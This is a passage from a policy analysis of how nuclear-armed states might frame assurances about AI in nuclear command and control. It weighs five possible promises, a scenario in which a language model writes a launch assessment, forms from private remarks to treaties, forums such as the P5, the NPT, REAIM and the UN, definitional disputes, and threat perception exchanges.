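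Some of the experts in Geneva wanted to go further. According to the GCSP summary, which is not a consensus document, they thought neural networks, the technology behind language models and image recognition, should not be used in any military system, least of all nuclear ones. They accepted rule-based programs for decision support if leaders had other sources to compare them with.

A ban that applies only to NC3 leaves a large gap. Shanahan warns that AI in intelligence and conventional military systems will also influence what leaders believe, and that they may not know it. Drafters can narrow the gap by applying the ban to the documents that reach leaders, whatever network the software runs on. Shanahan asks for less than a ban. He wants US leaders to require explicit disclosure whenever someone has used generative AI in an assessment that supports nuclear options. A state that rejects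 a ban might still promise to label such assessments.

This promise requires a bigger sacrifice than the previous ones because states would give up speed, and possibly accuracy, in the part of the system where minutes count. Pakistan, which has little time to assess an incoming missile from India, would give up more than the United States. The Western complaint about resolution 80/23 suggests that the United States, Britain and France would resist too. The promise also needs a definition of the banned technology, and Su and colleagues warn in their March 2025 paper that limits based on technical characteristics could quickly become outdated.

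### No AI against the other side's nuclear forces

The widest promise covers a state's actions against its rival: "We will not use AI to disrupt your nuclear command and control, or to track your missile submarines and mobile launchers." It is the only one of the five that addresses the rival's fear of losing its ability to retaliate, but it places no limits on AI in the state's own NC3.

A promise that covers only AI also leaves the state free to do the same things without it. A submarine is just as exposed if human sonar operators find it. For the command system, at least, a promise not to interfere at all, with or without AI, would make more sense. Experts from China and the United States have already discussed the dangers of cyber operations against command systems. According to Su and colleagues, the experts identified espionage against NC3 networks, attacks on systems that serve both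 military and civilian users, and third parties trying to provoke a conflict.

The part about tracking would require states to give up a lot, because they are already doing it or preparing to. Su and colleagues mention that in December 2023 Australia, Britain and the United States tested algorithms that process sonar data to track Chinese submarines. China has photographed the US naval base at Norfolk, Virginia, with a radar satellite that analysts believe carries AI processors. A navy would find it hard to stop looking for missile submarines while still looking for attack submarines, because it uses much of the same equipment for both.

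A promise not to attack command systems also has drawbacks. Most parts of the American system also serve conventional forces, so an enemy that made this promise would have to leave much of the US military's ordinary communications alone in a war. The promise also would not bind either side's partners. Ukraine's AI-guided drones damaged Russian early-warning radars and strategic bombers in 2024 and 2025, and an American promise to Moscow would not have covered those attacks unless it also dealt with help to third countries.

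### Six minutes and a machine-written assessment

Suppose a state's sensors indicate incoming missiles. A language model combines the readings with intelligence reports and writes a one-page assessment. According to the page, a large attack is under way, confidence is high and there are two options for retaliation. No officer has time to compare the page with the raw data. The leader, who has six minutes to decide, reads the page and approves a launch. Officers authenticate the order, and crews carry it out.

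| Promise | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A person takes the launch decision | Kept | The leader approved the launch, even if the attack was not real |
| People control what informs and executes the decision | Probably broken | Nobody checked the assessment before the leader relied on it |
| No automatic launch | Kept | A person gave the order at the time |
| No language models in assessments for nuclear decisions | Broken | A language model wrote the assessment |
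| No AI against the other side's nuclear forces | Kept | The promise does not cover how the state reaches its own decisions |

The "probably" is there because the government could point out that the leader was free to reject the page and that people handled the order at every later stage. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, would not accept this defence without knowing more about what the leader understood. In their view, a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise human control in any substantive sense.

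The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) offers a more usable test. Decision-makers must know when AI has generated an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions and confidence levels, and have the authority and time to disregard it. The leader in this case had the authority, but would have known who or what wrote the page only if it was labelled, and six minutes is hardly enough time to challenge it. If the parties wrote these conditions into the promise about informing and executing, it would be much harder to claim that the state had kept it. Without them, the two governments could disagree in good faith about whether it had.

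Small differences in wording also change what the ban on language models covers. If the ban applied only to models "in NC3" and the model ran at an intelligence agency, the state would have kept its promise even though the same page reached the same leader. Labeling the page would have fulfilled a promise to label machine-written assessments, but the leader would still have had six minutes.

If the rival had used AI to corrupt the sensor readings, it would also have broken its own promise not to disrupt the command system, and the leader could not have known in time.

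None of the five promises gives the leader more time. The three Western governments dealt with that separately in 2022, when they called for a process that allows leaders "sufficient time" in a crisis. The European Leadership Network recommends steps such as de-alerting, which lowers the readiness of nuclear forces so that a launch takes longer. A drafter mainly worried about this case should consider such a step alongside any promise about AI.

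### Whether a narrow promise is worth having

Shortly after the US–Chinese statement of November 2024, Saltini and Pan wrote in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2024) that commitments to keep humans in the loop provide "little more than an illusion of safety" unless states also limit the risk of an accidental launch. They accept that the statement rules out a machine taking control of nuclear weapons, but they think the more likely danger is an error that spreads through the system and reaches a person who trusts the output too much, or who distrusts it and hesitates when speed matters. Keeping a human in the loop does not remove either problem. They also worry that governments will treat the pledge as proof of having done their duty.

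Saltini and Pan take their alternative from the regulation of nuclear power. American regulators at first mainly prescribed safety features for reactors, but later also set measurable targets. By 1986 they had adopted the benchmark that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation. Saltini and Pan suggest that nuclear-armed states agree on a similar ceiling for the probability of an accidental launch, for example one in 10 million per year. Each state could then choose its own mix of people and machines, as long as the risk stayed below the ceiling.

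To estimate the risk, analysts would draw an event tree. They start with something that could go wrong, such as a model inventing threat data, and estimate how often it happens. They then multiply that figure by the probability that each successive safeguard fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that false data enters the system once in 10 years. Automatic checks miss it one time in 100, officers miss it one time in 100, and the leader orders a launch in one of every 100 cases that get through. The risk is then

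0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000001 per year,

or one in 10 million. If the officers have come to trust the model and miss one error in 10, the risk is 10 times higher. A person approves the launch in both cases, so a human-in-the-loop pledge would not register the difference. The analysts would repeat the exercise for every other kind of initial failure and add up the results.

The example is a good argument against relying on the narrow pledge alone, but I doubt that a numerical ceiling would work as an assurance. Saltini and Pan concede that these techniques have trouble with human and organisational factors, which are central to the six-minute case. They also accept that states may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence, but think trying would be worthwhile because it would expose the weakness of simpler pledges. A rival would be even less able to judge the risk, because it could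 not inspect the data behind the estimate. The ceiling looks more useful as a standard for a state's own engineers.

Some governments without nuclear weapons have a different objection. Officials from these governments have said in private, according to Su and colleagues, that a promise of human control could make human decisions to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. Zimbabwe (2025) voted for the draft of resolution 80/23 but said its vote was not "a license for any use or threat of use of nuclear weapons". The resolution addresses this concern by demanding human control "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons". Two rivals may not need that phrase between themselves, but they should consider including it if they want other countries to welcome their text.

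Su, Chernavskikh and Wan offer the main defence of starting small. Under their two-tier proposal, all nuclear-armed states would first commit to human control over nuclear decisions, then work out which uses of AI worry them most and set technical limits on those. The general principle would still apply as technology changed, and states could update the technical limits. They also think the principle is politically acceptable because it reduces the risk of war by mistake without requiring any state to make fundamental changes to its weapons or strategy. Shanahan likewise treats the 2024 statement as a first step.

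Little evidence yet shows that narrow promises grow into wider ones. China and the United States have not publicly extended their 2024 statement to cover AI used for warning or advice. The US had reported that Russia was reluctant even to negotiate a shared P5 commitment on human control. Talks on autonomous weapons, where a similar two-tier approach has gained support, are also moving slowly. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) reports that states agreed in November 2026 only to spend up to two more years developing possible rules, without committing to make them binding.

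Still, the two camps disagree less than the phrase "illusion of safety" suggests. Saltini and Pan want China and the United States to build on their commitment, and Su and colleagues do not think it is enough by itself. They differ mainly on what should come next. The narrow promise is worth making because it requires little of either country and rules out a terrible outcome. To make complacency less likely, the parties could add a sentence committing them to discuss, by a fixed date, which actions are critical to informing a decision.

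### The dispute over terms

Many of the disputed words come from the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, which deal mainly with conventional arms. Supporters of "meaningful human control" want a test that a token human presence would not satisfy. The campaign group Article 36 has described such terms as "overarching shorthand". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the group told the talks these terms need more specific obligations to give them substance.

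Russia rejects the phrase but has its own idea of control. In its 2025 submission to the UN, it wrote that states should choose the forms of human control themselves and can ensure this "by means other than direct control". The methods it lists include reliable equipment, limits on targets and on the area of use, testing, operator training and the ability to switch a system off. It also says that either a human operator or an "upper-level control system" should be able to intervene, so one machine supervising another might count as part of human control. The submission is about military AI in general, and Russia may hold its nuclear forces to a stricter standard, so a negotiator should ask whether it does.

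The Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026) summarizes the Russian position as holding that humans must remain accountable for lethal force and that each state decides how. In a June 2026 working paper, the Russian Federation (2026) added that even the definition of AI needs more work and that it would be premature to discuss restrictions before states agree on a "basic language". But it listed definitions and confidence-building measures among the subjects it is willing to discuss.

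The United States prefers the term "human judgment" for conventional weapons. A Pentagon directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Su and colleagues explain that terms like "control" and "in the loop" can suggest that someone steers a weapon continuously from launch to impact, which is often impossible. American policy on nuclear weapons is stricter and does use "in the loop". A Chinese or Russian negotiator could therefore ask Washington to keep its nuclear wording without reopening the argument about drones.

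Diplomats in Geneva have tried to combine "judgement" and "control" in one phrase. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* reports that 42 states, including France but not Britain, thought draft rules built around "appropriate human judgement and control" were ready for negotiation. Russia rejected a very similar phrase in its 2025 submission, so the compromise would not solve the problem for a text that Russia has to sign.

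China's public statements favour the unqualified term "human control" and the phrase "ultimate responsibility". Its November 2025 white paper connects control with preventing "unauthorized actions". This wording may reflect a concern that machines and subordinates obey the leadership, which differs somewhat from the American concern that a person approve each critical step. This interpretation rests on a single sentence, so a negotiator should test it before relying on it.

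China and the United States define "NC3" differently. According to Su and colleagues, the term in China refers primarily to the software and applications of command-and-control systems. The American definition covers the infrastructure for situational awareness, planning, decision-making and directing forces. If the two governments promised not to attack each other's "NC3", Washington might think its warning satellites were safe while Beijing thought the promise covered only command software.

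Even allies describe AI differently. The United States told the UN in 2025 that AI may mean machines' ability to perform tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence, and acknowledged that the term can be interpreted in different ways. The United Kingdom used a similar description but added "especially when the machines learn from data". Old rule-based warning software fits the American description more easily than the British one because it does not learn from data.

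An agreed bilingual glossary can remove some of these misunderstandings. The P5 already have a joint Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms, and the GCSP summary proposes adding terms on AI and NC3, partly because discussing terminology would be a good way to start a dialogue. For an assurance between China and the United States, each entry should give the term in Chinese and English, a description of what the thing does and an example that both sides accept. The entry for NC3 would specify whether it includes satellites, radars, command posts and communication links. The entry for "control" could use the conditions about knowing, challenging and disregarding an assessment. Both language versions should have equal standing, so that neither government can fall back on its own translation.

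A full glossary could take years, and a government that wanted to avoid limits could use the unfinished work as an excuse. Defining only the words that appear in the assurance is safer. Sometimes the drafters can avoid a disputed word by describing the action they want. "No assessment written by software will reach the leader until an officer has compared it with the sensor data" would rule out the six-minute case without using "AI", "NC3" or "meaningful human control".

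## Choosing the form and the forum

Once two governments know what they want to promise, they have to decide how to record the promise and where to negotiate it. The forms that are quickest to agree on are also the easiest to disown. Nuclear-armed states often stay away from forums with many members or vote against the texts those forums produce.

### Six forms, from a private remark to a treaty

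| Form | How fast | How deniable | After a change of leader | Cost of breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private spoken remark | One conversation | Very, since each side can remember it differently | Usually lapses | The trust of one counterpart |
| Public readout (each side's own summary of a meeting) | Hours, after some preparation | A government cannot deny its own summary but can dispute the other's | Stays on record, but a successor can ignore it | Embarrassment |
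| Parallel national statements | Days or weeks, with no shared text to negotiate | Each side is bound only by its own words | Lasts as national policy until someone changes it | The rival may withdraw its own statement |
| Joint written statement | Days if the wording already exists, otherwise months | Hardly, because there is one text | A successor can reaffirm it or let it fade | A public breach with every signatory |
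| Politically binding agreement | Months or years | Hardly | Officials and procedures may keep it going | The other side may stop keeping its part |
| Treaty | Years | Not at all | Binds the state until it expires or someone withdraws | A breach of international law |

Speech alone is a poor way to give an assurance about AI, because the assurance would cover conduct with no end date. Private remarks have sometimes worked. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Robert Kennedy, the US attorney general, told the Soviet ambassador that American missiles would leave Turkey, provided Moscow kept the promise secret. That promise concerned one visible act that would soon be over, and the missiles were gone within six months. In February 1990 the US secretary of state, James Baker, told Mikhail Gorbachev that NATO's jurisdiction would not move "one inch" to the east. His remark, like an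 assurance about AI, concerned conduct with no end date, and Russian and Western officials still argue about whether it was a promise and what it covered.

A readout makes a statement public, but nobody has to explain it. After the Biden–Xi meeting of November 2024, China's foreign ministry did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the sentence about human control, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*.

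Joint statements can be almost as quick to produce as readouts if the parties reuse an old sentence. Ronald Reagan said in his 1984 State of the Union address that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Reagan and Gorbachev put the sentence in a joint statement in 1985, the P5 repeated it in January 2022, and Trump, Xi and Putin did so in Shenzhen in November 2026. The three governments published similar versions of the Shenzhen text. The main difference noted in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) was the order of the names. The 2024 sentence on human control could be reused in the same way, since China and the United States have already agreed to its wording.

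A politically binding agreement is more detailed than a joint statement. It sets out obligations, dates and procedures, as the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran did, but the parties do not ratify it. Negotiators worked on that deal for nearly two years, and the United States left it 16 months after a new president took office. Treaties are more durable, but less than their reputation suggests. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and from the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019. Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty capping the two largest arsenals, three years before it expired in February 2026.

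### What happened to earlier unverified promises

In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and take tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines. He invited Moscow to respond in kind. Gorbachev did so eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended the Soviet pledges in January 1992. The two sides negotiated no common text, and they almost certainly could not have completed a treaty before the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991.

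Both countries took thousands of warheads out of service, and the United States finished its withdrawals by mid-1992. Russia's record is harder to judge because neither government let the other count what it stored or destroyed. In 2004 an American official said that Russia had not fully kept its pledges. Russia replied that it had kept them almost entirely, and that they had been gestures of goodwill, not obligations. The United States has since moved away from its own pledges too. Congress has ordered a new nuclear-armed cruise missile for the navy, which would put back at sea the kind of weapon that Bush removed. Parallel statements achieved more in a few months than most treaties do in years, but they left each government as the only judge of whether it had kept its pledges.

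The detargeting pledges required much less. In January 1994 Bill Clinton and Yeltsin announced that by the end of May neither country would keep its strategic missiles aimed at the other. Clinton and Jiang Zemin made a similar announcement in Beijing in June 1998. American crews either pointed their missiles at open ocean or left them without a target, and they could restore the wartime targets within minutes. Neither side could see what the other had loaded into its missiles' computers. No government has formally withdrawn these pledges, and in January 2022 the P5 repeated that they were not targeting one another or any other state.

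Detargeting pledges are the closest precedent for an assurance about AI, because they too concern settings inside a weapon system that a rival cannot inspect and the owner can quickly change. They have lasted for three decades partly because they are easy to keep and nobody could tell if a state broke them. A bare statement on human control might last as long for the same reasons, so its survival would be little evidence that states were keeping it.

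The P5 statement of January 2022 fared worse. Seven weeks after the five governments issued it, Russia invaded Ukraine, and within days Putin put Russia's nuclear deterrent forces on higher alert. The United States broke off its strategic stability dialogue with Russia, which had met three times under Biden, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Russia has not used a nuclear weapon, so it has not literally broken the promise. But the five had also presented the statement as a sign that they wanted to avoid military confrontation with one another, and it soon lost that part of its value. A state could likewise keep an assurance about AI to the letter while doing something else that made its rival stop believing anything it said.

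No-first-use pledges have the longest record. China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. The Soviet Union made the same promise in 1982, and Russia dropped it in its 1993 military doctrine. After German reunification, Warsaw Pact records became public, and many Western analysts concluded from them that the Soviet pledge had never governed the alliance's war plans. India formally adopted the policy in 2003, with an exception for chemical and biological attacks, and in 2019 its defence minister said that what happened in future would depend on the circumstances.

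Every Chinese leader since Mao has repeated the pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, but American officials still doubt that it would hold in a war. Relations between the parties probably matter more than repetition. In 1994 China and Russia promised not to use nuclear weapons first against each other and not to target each other, and in 2001 they wrote both promises into a friendship treaty. A political assurance can therefore become a legal one, at least between governments on good terms.

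For AI, these cases favour a joint written sentence supported by a published national policy on each side. Neither makes the promise verifiable, but the joint text prevents the kind of argument over who promised what that has followed the Shenzhen understanding on military AI. The national policy gives officers and engineers instructions that still apply after the summit, and the rival can ask about it.

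### Talks between two or three governments

China and the United States last held a formal meeting on nuclear arms control in November 2023. China then declined to continue, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan. The Arms Control Association reports that officials have met quietly in 2026 on the sidelines of multilateral gatherings, but those meetings were about American allegations that China has resumed nuclear testing.

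The two governments have been more willing to talk about AI. Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 on the channel for AI incidents, and they also scheduled an AI dialogue for November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. But Trump said that the United States was well ahead in AI and that he was "not looking to open it up". This attitude would make it hard to discuss how particular systems work, but the United States could make a promise about who decides on nuclear use without revealing anything about its models.

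Both sets of talks could easily leave out AI in nuclear forces. Officials in an AI dialogue may lack the authority to discuss nuclear command, and nuclear negotiators may regard AI as someone else's responsibility. If the presidents want progress, they should name the group that will handle the issue and include people from both fields.

Washington and Moscow have had no regular nuclear dialogue since the invasion of Ukraine. The most promising opening is the three-way dialogue on nuclear risks that Trump, Xi and Putin announced in Shenzhen, although their declaration set out no steps for managing those risks. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that Xi also proposed regular high-level exchanges among the three countries.

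The dialogue could stall over the size of each state's arsenal. Kang puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads and those of Russia and the United States at more than 5,000 each, and China has long said that the other two must make deep cuts before it accepts limits. Trump told Fox News that Chinese officials answer his requests to stop building by asking whether he will give up 2,000 weapons. The Arms Control Association points out that Xi's published remarks in Shenzhen did not repeat the demand for prior cuts, but one omission is weak evidence of a change in policy. States can give assurances about AI before this dispute ends and without conceding anything about the size of their forces, because a state with 600 warheads can keep people in control of them just as well as a state with 5,000.

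### The P5 process and the NPT

The P5 have met as a group since 2009 to discuss doctrine, terminology and nuclear risks. Including Britain and France helps because both have already accepted the wider wording about informing and executing decisions. The main difficulty is Russia's reluctance to negotiate a shared commitment. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Kimball (2026), who directs the Arms Control Association, warns more generally that five-sided talks could lead to "further inaction" because the states' forces and strategic cultures are so different. He wants the United States to start separate talks with Russia and China immediately, and thinks these might produce results sooner.

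The NPT's 2026 Review Conference ended in May without an agreed outcome, as had the previous two. By Kimball's account, the P5 forced the removal of every passage that would have committed them to begin disarmament negotiations, or even to pursue discussions urgently. The final draft only called on them to engage in "constructive dialogue", and the conference could not agree on that either. The American delegation criticised China's nuclear build-up at the conference and said it had proposed multilateral talks on strategic stability. In October a UN committee adopted a Japanese-led resolution that refers to the conference's failure and urges the nuclear weapon states to fulfil their obligations. China and Russia voted against it and the United States and France abstained, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*.

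The NPT is therefore a poor place to negotiate an assurance, but it has been useful for publishing them. No other state had to approve the Western working paper of 2022 or the Russian and American reports of 2026, and other governments can quote them for years. Two rivals could privately agree to put the same sentence in their next reports, which would be close to a joint statement but would not require a ceremony.

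### The 2023 Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

The American Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, issued in November 2023, is a set of voluntary guidelines. States that endorse it agree, among other things, to test military AI properly, to have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and to build systems that people can switch off when they don't work as intended.

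The final version of the declaration left out the sentence on nuclear weapons. The main objection to the sentence seems to have been non-nuclear states' worry that it would make nuclear use look legitimate. This objection is reasonable, because a government that considers every use of nuclear weapons unlawful does not want to sign a text about the proper way to order their use. Kimball says diplomacy to promote the declaration's principles has stalled under the second Trump administration.

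The sentence on human control returned ten months later in the non-binding "Blueprint for Action" from the 2024 Seoul summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The REAIM summits bring governments together with companies and researchers. The Blueprint adds that human control does not prejudice the ultimate goal of a world without nuclear weapons. About 60 governments endorsed it, most of them without nuclear weapons. The Western nuclear powers gave up nothing by accepting this addition, since the NPT already commits them to pursue disarmament. The endorsements suggest that a few words can meet much of the objection about legitimacy, although states that disliked the text were free to stay out, as China did.

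REAIM has since become a weaker forum for this purpose. Neither China nor the United States signed the outcome document of its February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain. Kimball praises the process but finds that it lacks American, Russian and Chinese support and that its agenda is too broad to deal with nuclear operations properly. Su and colleagues are more hopeful and recommend it as a place where nuclear-armed and other states can compare views and align their principles. The next summit is due in Nairobi in April 2027. It could help build support for an assurance that the main rivals have negotiated elsewhere, but it is unlikely to produce one.

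### The General Assembly and resolution 80/23

Mexico drafted resolution 80/23, the General Assembly's first on AI in nuclear command systems. The resolution passed in committee in autumn 2025 with 115 votes in favour, 8 against and 44 abstentions (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The full Assembly adopted it that December with almost the same result, but resolutions of this kind do not bind states.

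None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for the resolution, but this does not mean that they all reject human control. The preamble quotes promises that four of them had made, in the US–Chinese statement of 2024 and in French and British policy, and the UN General Assembly urges other states to make similar declarations. The United States, France and Britain nevertheless voted against the resolution, and China abstained.

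Their reasons are only partly public. The United States shares the Western complaint that AI's benefits are neglected, but it also objects more broadly to UN involvement. When it voted against a separate resolution on military AI at the same session, it warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over the technology. It had supported a similar resolution a year earlier, before the change of administration. In October 2026 the American delegation told the committee that the UN was not the right place to discuss superintelligence in the military domain, according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*.

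Russia also voted against the broader resolution. In other UN documents it has objected to undefined terms for human control, and those objections would apply to the nuclear text. The other states' motives are harder to establish. India and Pakistan support having humans decide on nuclear use, so their abstentions probably reflect doubts about the text or the forum.

Mexico had weakened its draft to attract more votes, but delegates' explanations afterwards indicate that this achieved little with the nuclear powers. In the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Egypt regretted that the text had lost much of its ambition on disarmament and that the nuclear weapon states had still "elected to turn their back". Switzerland welcomed the changes and voted in favour, but thought the text did not address what is specific to human control in the nuclear field and was vague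 about follow-up. It also wanted more on how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. Japan, which relies on American nuclear protection, abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities.

A revised text could include a paragraph on the benefits of AI, such as more reliable warning. This might persuade Japan to support it, and would test whether the Western governments' stated reason was their real one. The United States probably would not vote for it, given its position on UN discussion of military AI.

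The resolution urges nuclear weapon states to publish policies stating how they keep their command systems under human control, and to inform "relevant forums" voluntarily about how they carry this out. This request has received less attention than the vote, but it is the most useful part of the resolution for a drafter. Kimball would go further and have all nuclear-armed states report regularly to a standing group of government experts, who would discuss the risks of particular tools and consider limits on them. States are unlikely to accept that soon, but a government that wants to make its promise more believable can publish such a policy even if it did not vote for the resolution.

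States that have banned nuclear weapons are also asking for human control of them. On December 4, 2026, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called for it at the end of a New York conference that the nuclear powers did not attend, according to Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026). If even these governments can endorse human control, the worry about legitimacy is more about how a text presents the principle than about the principle itself.

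### Including India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea

The P5 process excludes these four states, and none of them takes part in the NPT's review conferences as a member. If the P5 invited them to join a P5 text, many NPT members would object to any document that seemed to recognise them as nuclear weapon states, and India would be reluctant to adopt rules that five other countries had written for themselves. India told the UN in October 2026 that disarmament should proceed step by step within a universal and non-discriminatory framework, News India Times reported.

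One solution is for each state to make its own statement at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where all nine nuclear-armed states are already members. The Conference works by consensus and has not produced a treaty since 1996, but a government can read out a statement there without anyone's consent, as India did in February 2026. The others could do the same, on an agreed day if possible, and the secretariat could circulate the statements together.

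India and Pakistan could also exchange assurances directly. They have kept some nuclear agreements going even after wars and crises. Under a 1988 pact, they promise not to attack each other's nuclear facilities and exchange lists of them every January, which they continued to do after the fighting of May 2025. They could send short letters on human control with the lists. India may resist a purely bilateral arrangement because its nuclear forces are also meant to deter China, so the letters should leave both countries free to make the same promise to others.

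Israel needs wording that does not require it to admit that it has nuclear weapons. It could say "no state should allow a machine to decide on the use of nuclear weapons", but not "we will keep people in control of our nuclear weapons". However, a statement of principle in the third person is weaker than a promise, and Israel's neighbours would notice the difference.

North Korea is the hardest case. Its 2022 law provides for an "automatic" strike, and its government may see uncertainty about what would trigger that strike as useful protection. China or Russia is better placed than the United States to ask what "automatic" means. The other eight nuclear-armed states should not make their own assurances conditional on an answer, since that would give Pyongyang a veto over them. Su and colleagues also mention Creating an Environment for Nuclear Disarmament, an informal initiative whose working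 groups include nuclear-armed and non-nuclear states. It could at least help with India, Pakistan and Israel.

### No first use and Taiwan

China regards no first use as the most important promise a nuclear-armed state can make, and in 2024 its officials urged the other nuclear powers to adopt the policy. The United States has always refused, largely because allies in Europe and Asia want it to keep the option of responding to an overwhelming conventional attack with nuclear weapons. A Chinese negotiator may therefore ask why Washington will promise that a human would order any nuclear first strike but won't promise never to launch one. The question has some merit, and it is likely to come up if the United States asks China for a wider promise about warning and advice. India might support Beijing on this point, since it said in October 2026 that it was ready to turn its own no-first-use policy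 into a multilateral legal arrangement.

China does not always link the two issues. In November 2024, Xi accepted the sentence on human control without any American concession on no first use. Negotiators could repeat that approach and keep the subjects in separate documents. If China insists on mentioning its no-first-use policy, each side could state its own position in the preamble, and the joint promise could cover only AI.

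Taiwan poses a different kind of threat, because disputes over it can end talks at any time. China suspended the official nuclear talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to the island, yet the two presidents agreed on their sentence in Lima four months later. A promise between leaders can evidently survive a collapse of talks between officials, or even be made during one. The parties could further protect an assurance by stating that it remains in force when other talks are suspended. Anything that requires regular meetings, such as a discussion of which actions are critical to a nuclear decision, will remain vulnerable to suspension over another arms sale.

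### The call for a treaty

Some people consider all of these political forms inadequate. In July 2026, more than 200 Nobel laureates and other experts, including AI specialists from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, met at Castel Gandolfo, the papal summer residence outside Rome. Their Rome Declaration called for an international treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems, to preserve meaningful human control (Clarke 2026, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*).

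The argument for a treaty is that any other form of assurance depends on the goodwill of whoever is in office. Kimball, who spoke at the assembly, called changeable national policies and executive orders "inadequate" and asked for clear and enforceable prohibitions. The history of the tactical weapons pledges partly supports him, since Moscow was able to say it had never taken on an obligation.

A binding agreement faces formidable obstacles, however. Lawyers cannot apply the term "reckless" to warning software, and Russia rejects "meaningful human control" as undefined. In the United States, a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, and the current administration opposes international regulation of AI. Nobody yet knows how to verify limits on software inside another country's command system, and the Senate has rarely approved major nuclear arms treaties without some means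 of verification. Even Kimball would accept a commitment to human control "through coordinated action" in place of a binding agreement.

A treaty limited to the launch decision would be easier to write, but it would mainly give legal force to what most nuclear-armed states already say they do. Agreeing on definitions and ratifying it could take years, while the systems that produce warnings and advice kept changing. Trump and Xi could put the 2024 sentence into a joint text at the G20 summit in Miami this month and ask Putin to accept it as the first item of the three-way dialogue. States could still work on a treaty. China and Russia put their 1994 promises to each other into one seven years later.

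## Exchanging threat perceptions

Two governments drafting any assurance have to decide which uses of AI it should address, and each knows its own worries better than the other's. A threat perception exchange is a structured conversation in which each side says which of the other's systems or practices it fears, and why. Neither side promises anything during the exchange, and they do not have to agree about deterrence, disarmament or the ethics of military AI. If it goes well, they produce a list of which fears both sides hold, which only one side holds and which come from a mistake. Drafters can then write the assurance around the fears that matter most.

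### The origin of fear mapping

The idea of exchanging threat perceptions about nuclear AI goes back to the European Leadership Network's *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023), a survey of Russian literature by the analyst Oleg Shakirov. Shakirov thought that worst-case fears, such as a faulty or hacked system starting a nuclear war, pervaded much of the debate. As a remedy, he proposed "fear-mapping", in which states would brainstorm every fear they had about AI in nuclear command and decision-making, then analyse each one and work out how to avoid the danger.

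*AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini 2023), the final report of the same project, adopted the idea and credited it to Shakirov. In this version, the P5 would tell one another, and states without nuclear weapons, what worries them about advances in nuclear AI. A UN body such as the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) could design the exercise and collate the answers. Saltini emphasised communicating the fears, while Shakirov emphasised analysing them. An exchange needs both, because a government that announces a fear without examining it may only seem to be making an accusation.

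In 2025 Su and colleagues made a similar proposal without using the term. They want nuclear-armed states to name the specific attributes of AI systems they find destabilising, work out where in nuclear command each risk could appear, and look for ways to reduce it. A UN study could start the process by asking governments for their views.

### The exchanges held so far

An early precedent is a dialogue between Chinese and American experts on cyber threats to NC3. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, published the results in April 2021. The dangers that Su and colleagues report, such as espionage and provocation by third parties, can arise even if neither state plans to attack the other's nuclear forces. Experts can discuss such cases fairly openly because neither side has to admit to hostile intentions.

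The European Leadership Network, an organisation of more than 300 past, present and future European leaders, held an exchange on AI in 2023, with funding from the US State Department. It commissioned four literature surveys, on Chinese, French, Russian and British thinking, and took the American view from public documents. The surveys' authors presented them at a first workshop. Analysts, scholars, defence practitioners and people from private companies attended a second, which included experts from all five countries. In two tabletop exercises, they talked through imagined crises, acting on the belief that an adversary had put AI into its NC3 or was using AI-enhanced tools.

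Saltini found that all five countries saw AI as useful for warning, surveillance, decision support and communications, and that none accepted complete automation of nuclear decisions. All five feared that a rival would adopt advanced AI first, and that operators would put too much trust in wrong or tampered data. They differed on what keeping a human in the loop requires. The project also exposed general confusion among arms control experts about what AI is. Some of the agreement may therefore be superficial, since people who fear "AI in early warning" may mean different technologies by it.

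Literature surveys also leave it unclear what the writers they quote meant. Su and Yuan (2023), in *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*, translate a Chinese passage that lists three ways to combine AI with nuclear weapons: better intelligence analysis and advice, better command systems, and launchers with more autonomy to strike. The passage reads more like a description of what any nuclear power might do than a plan for China, and two analysts from China's armed forces quoted in the same survey start from an article by a Western scholar. An American reader could still take the passage for China's plan. In a conversation, someone could have asked the writers what they meant.

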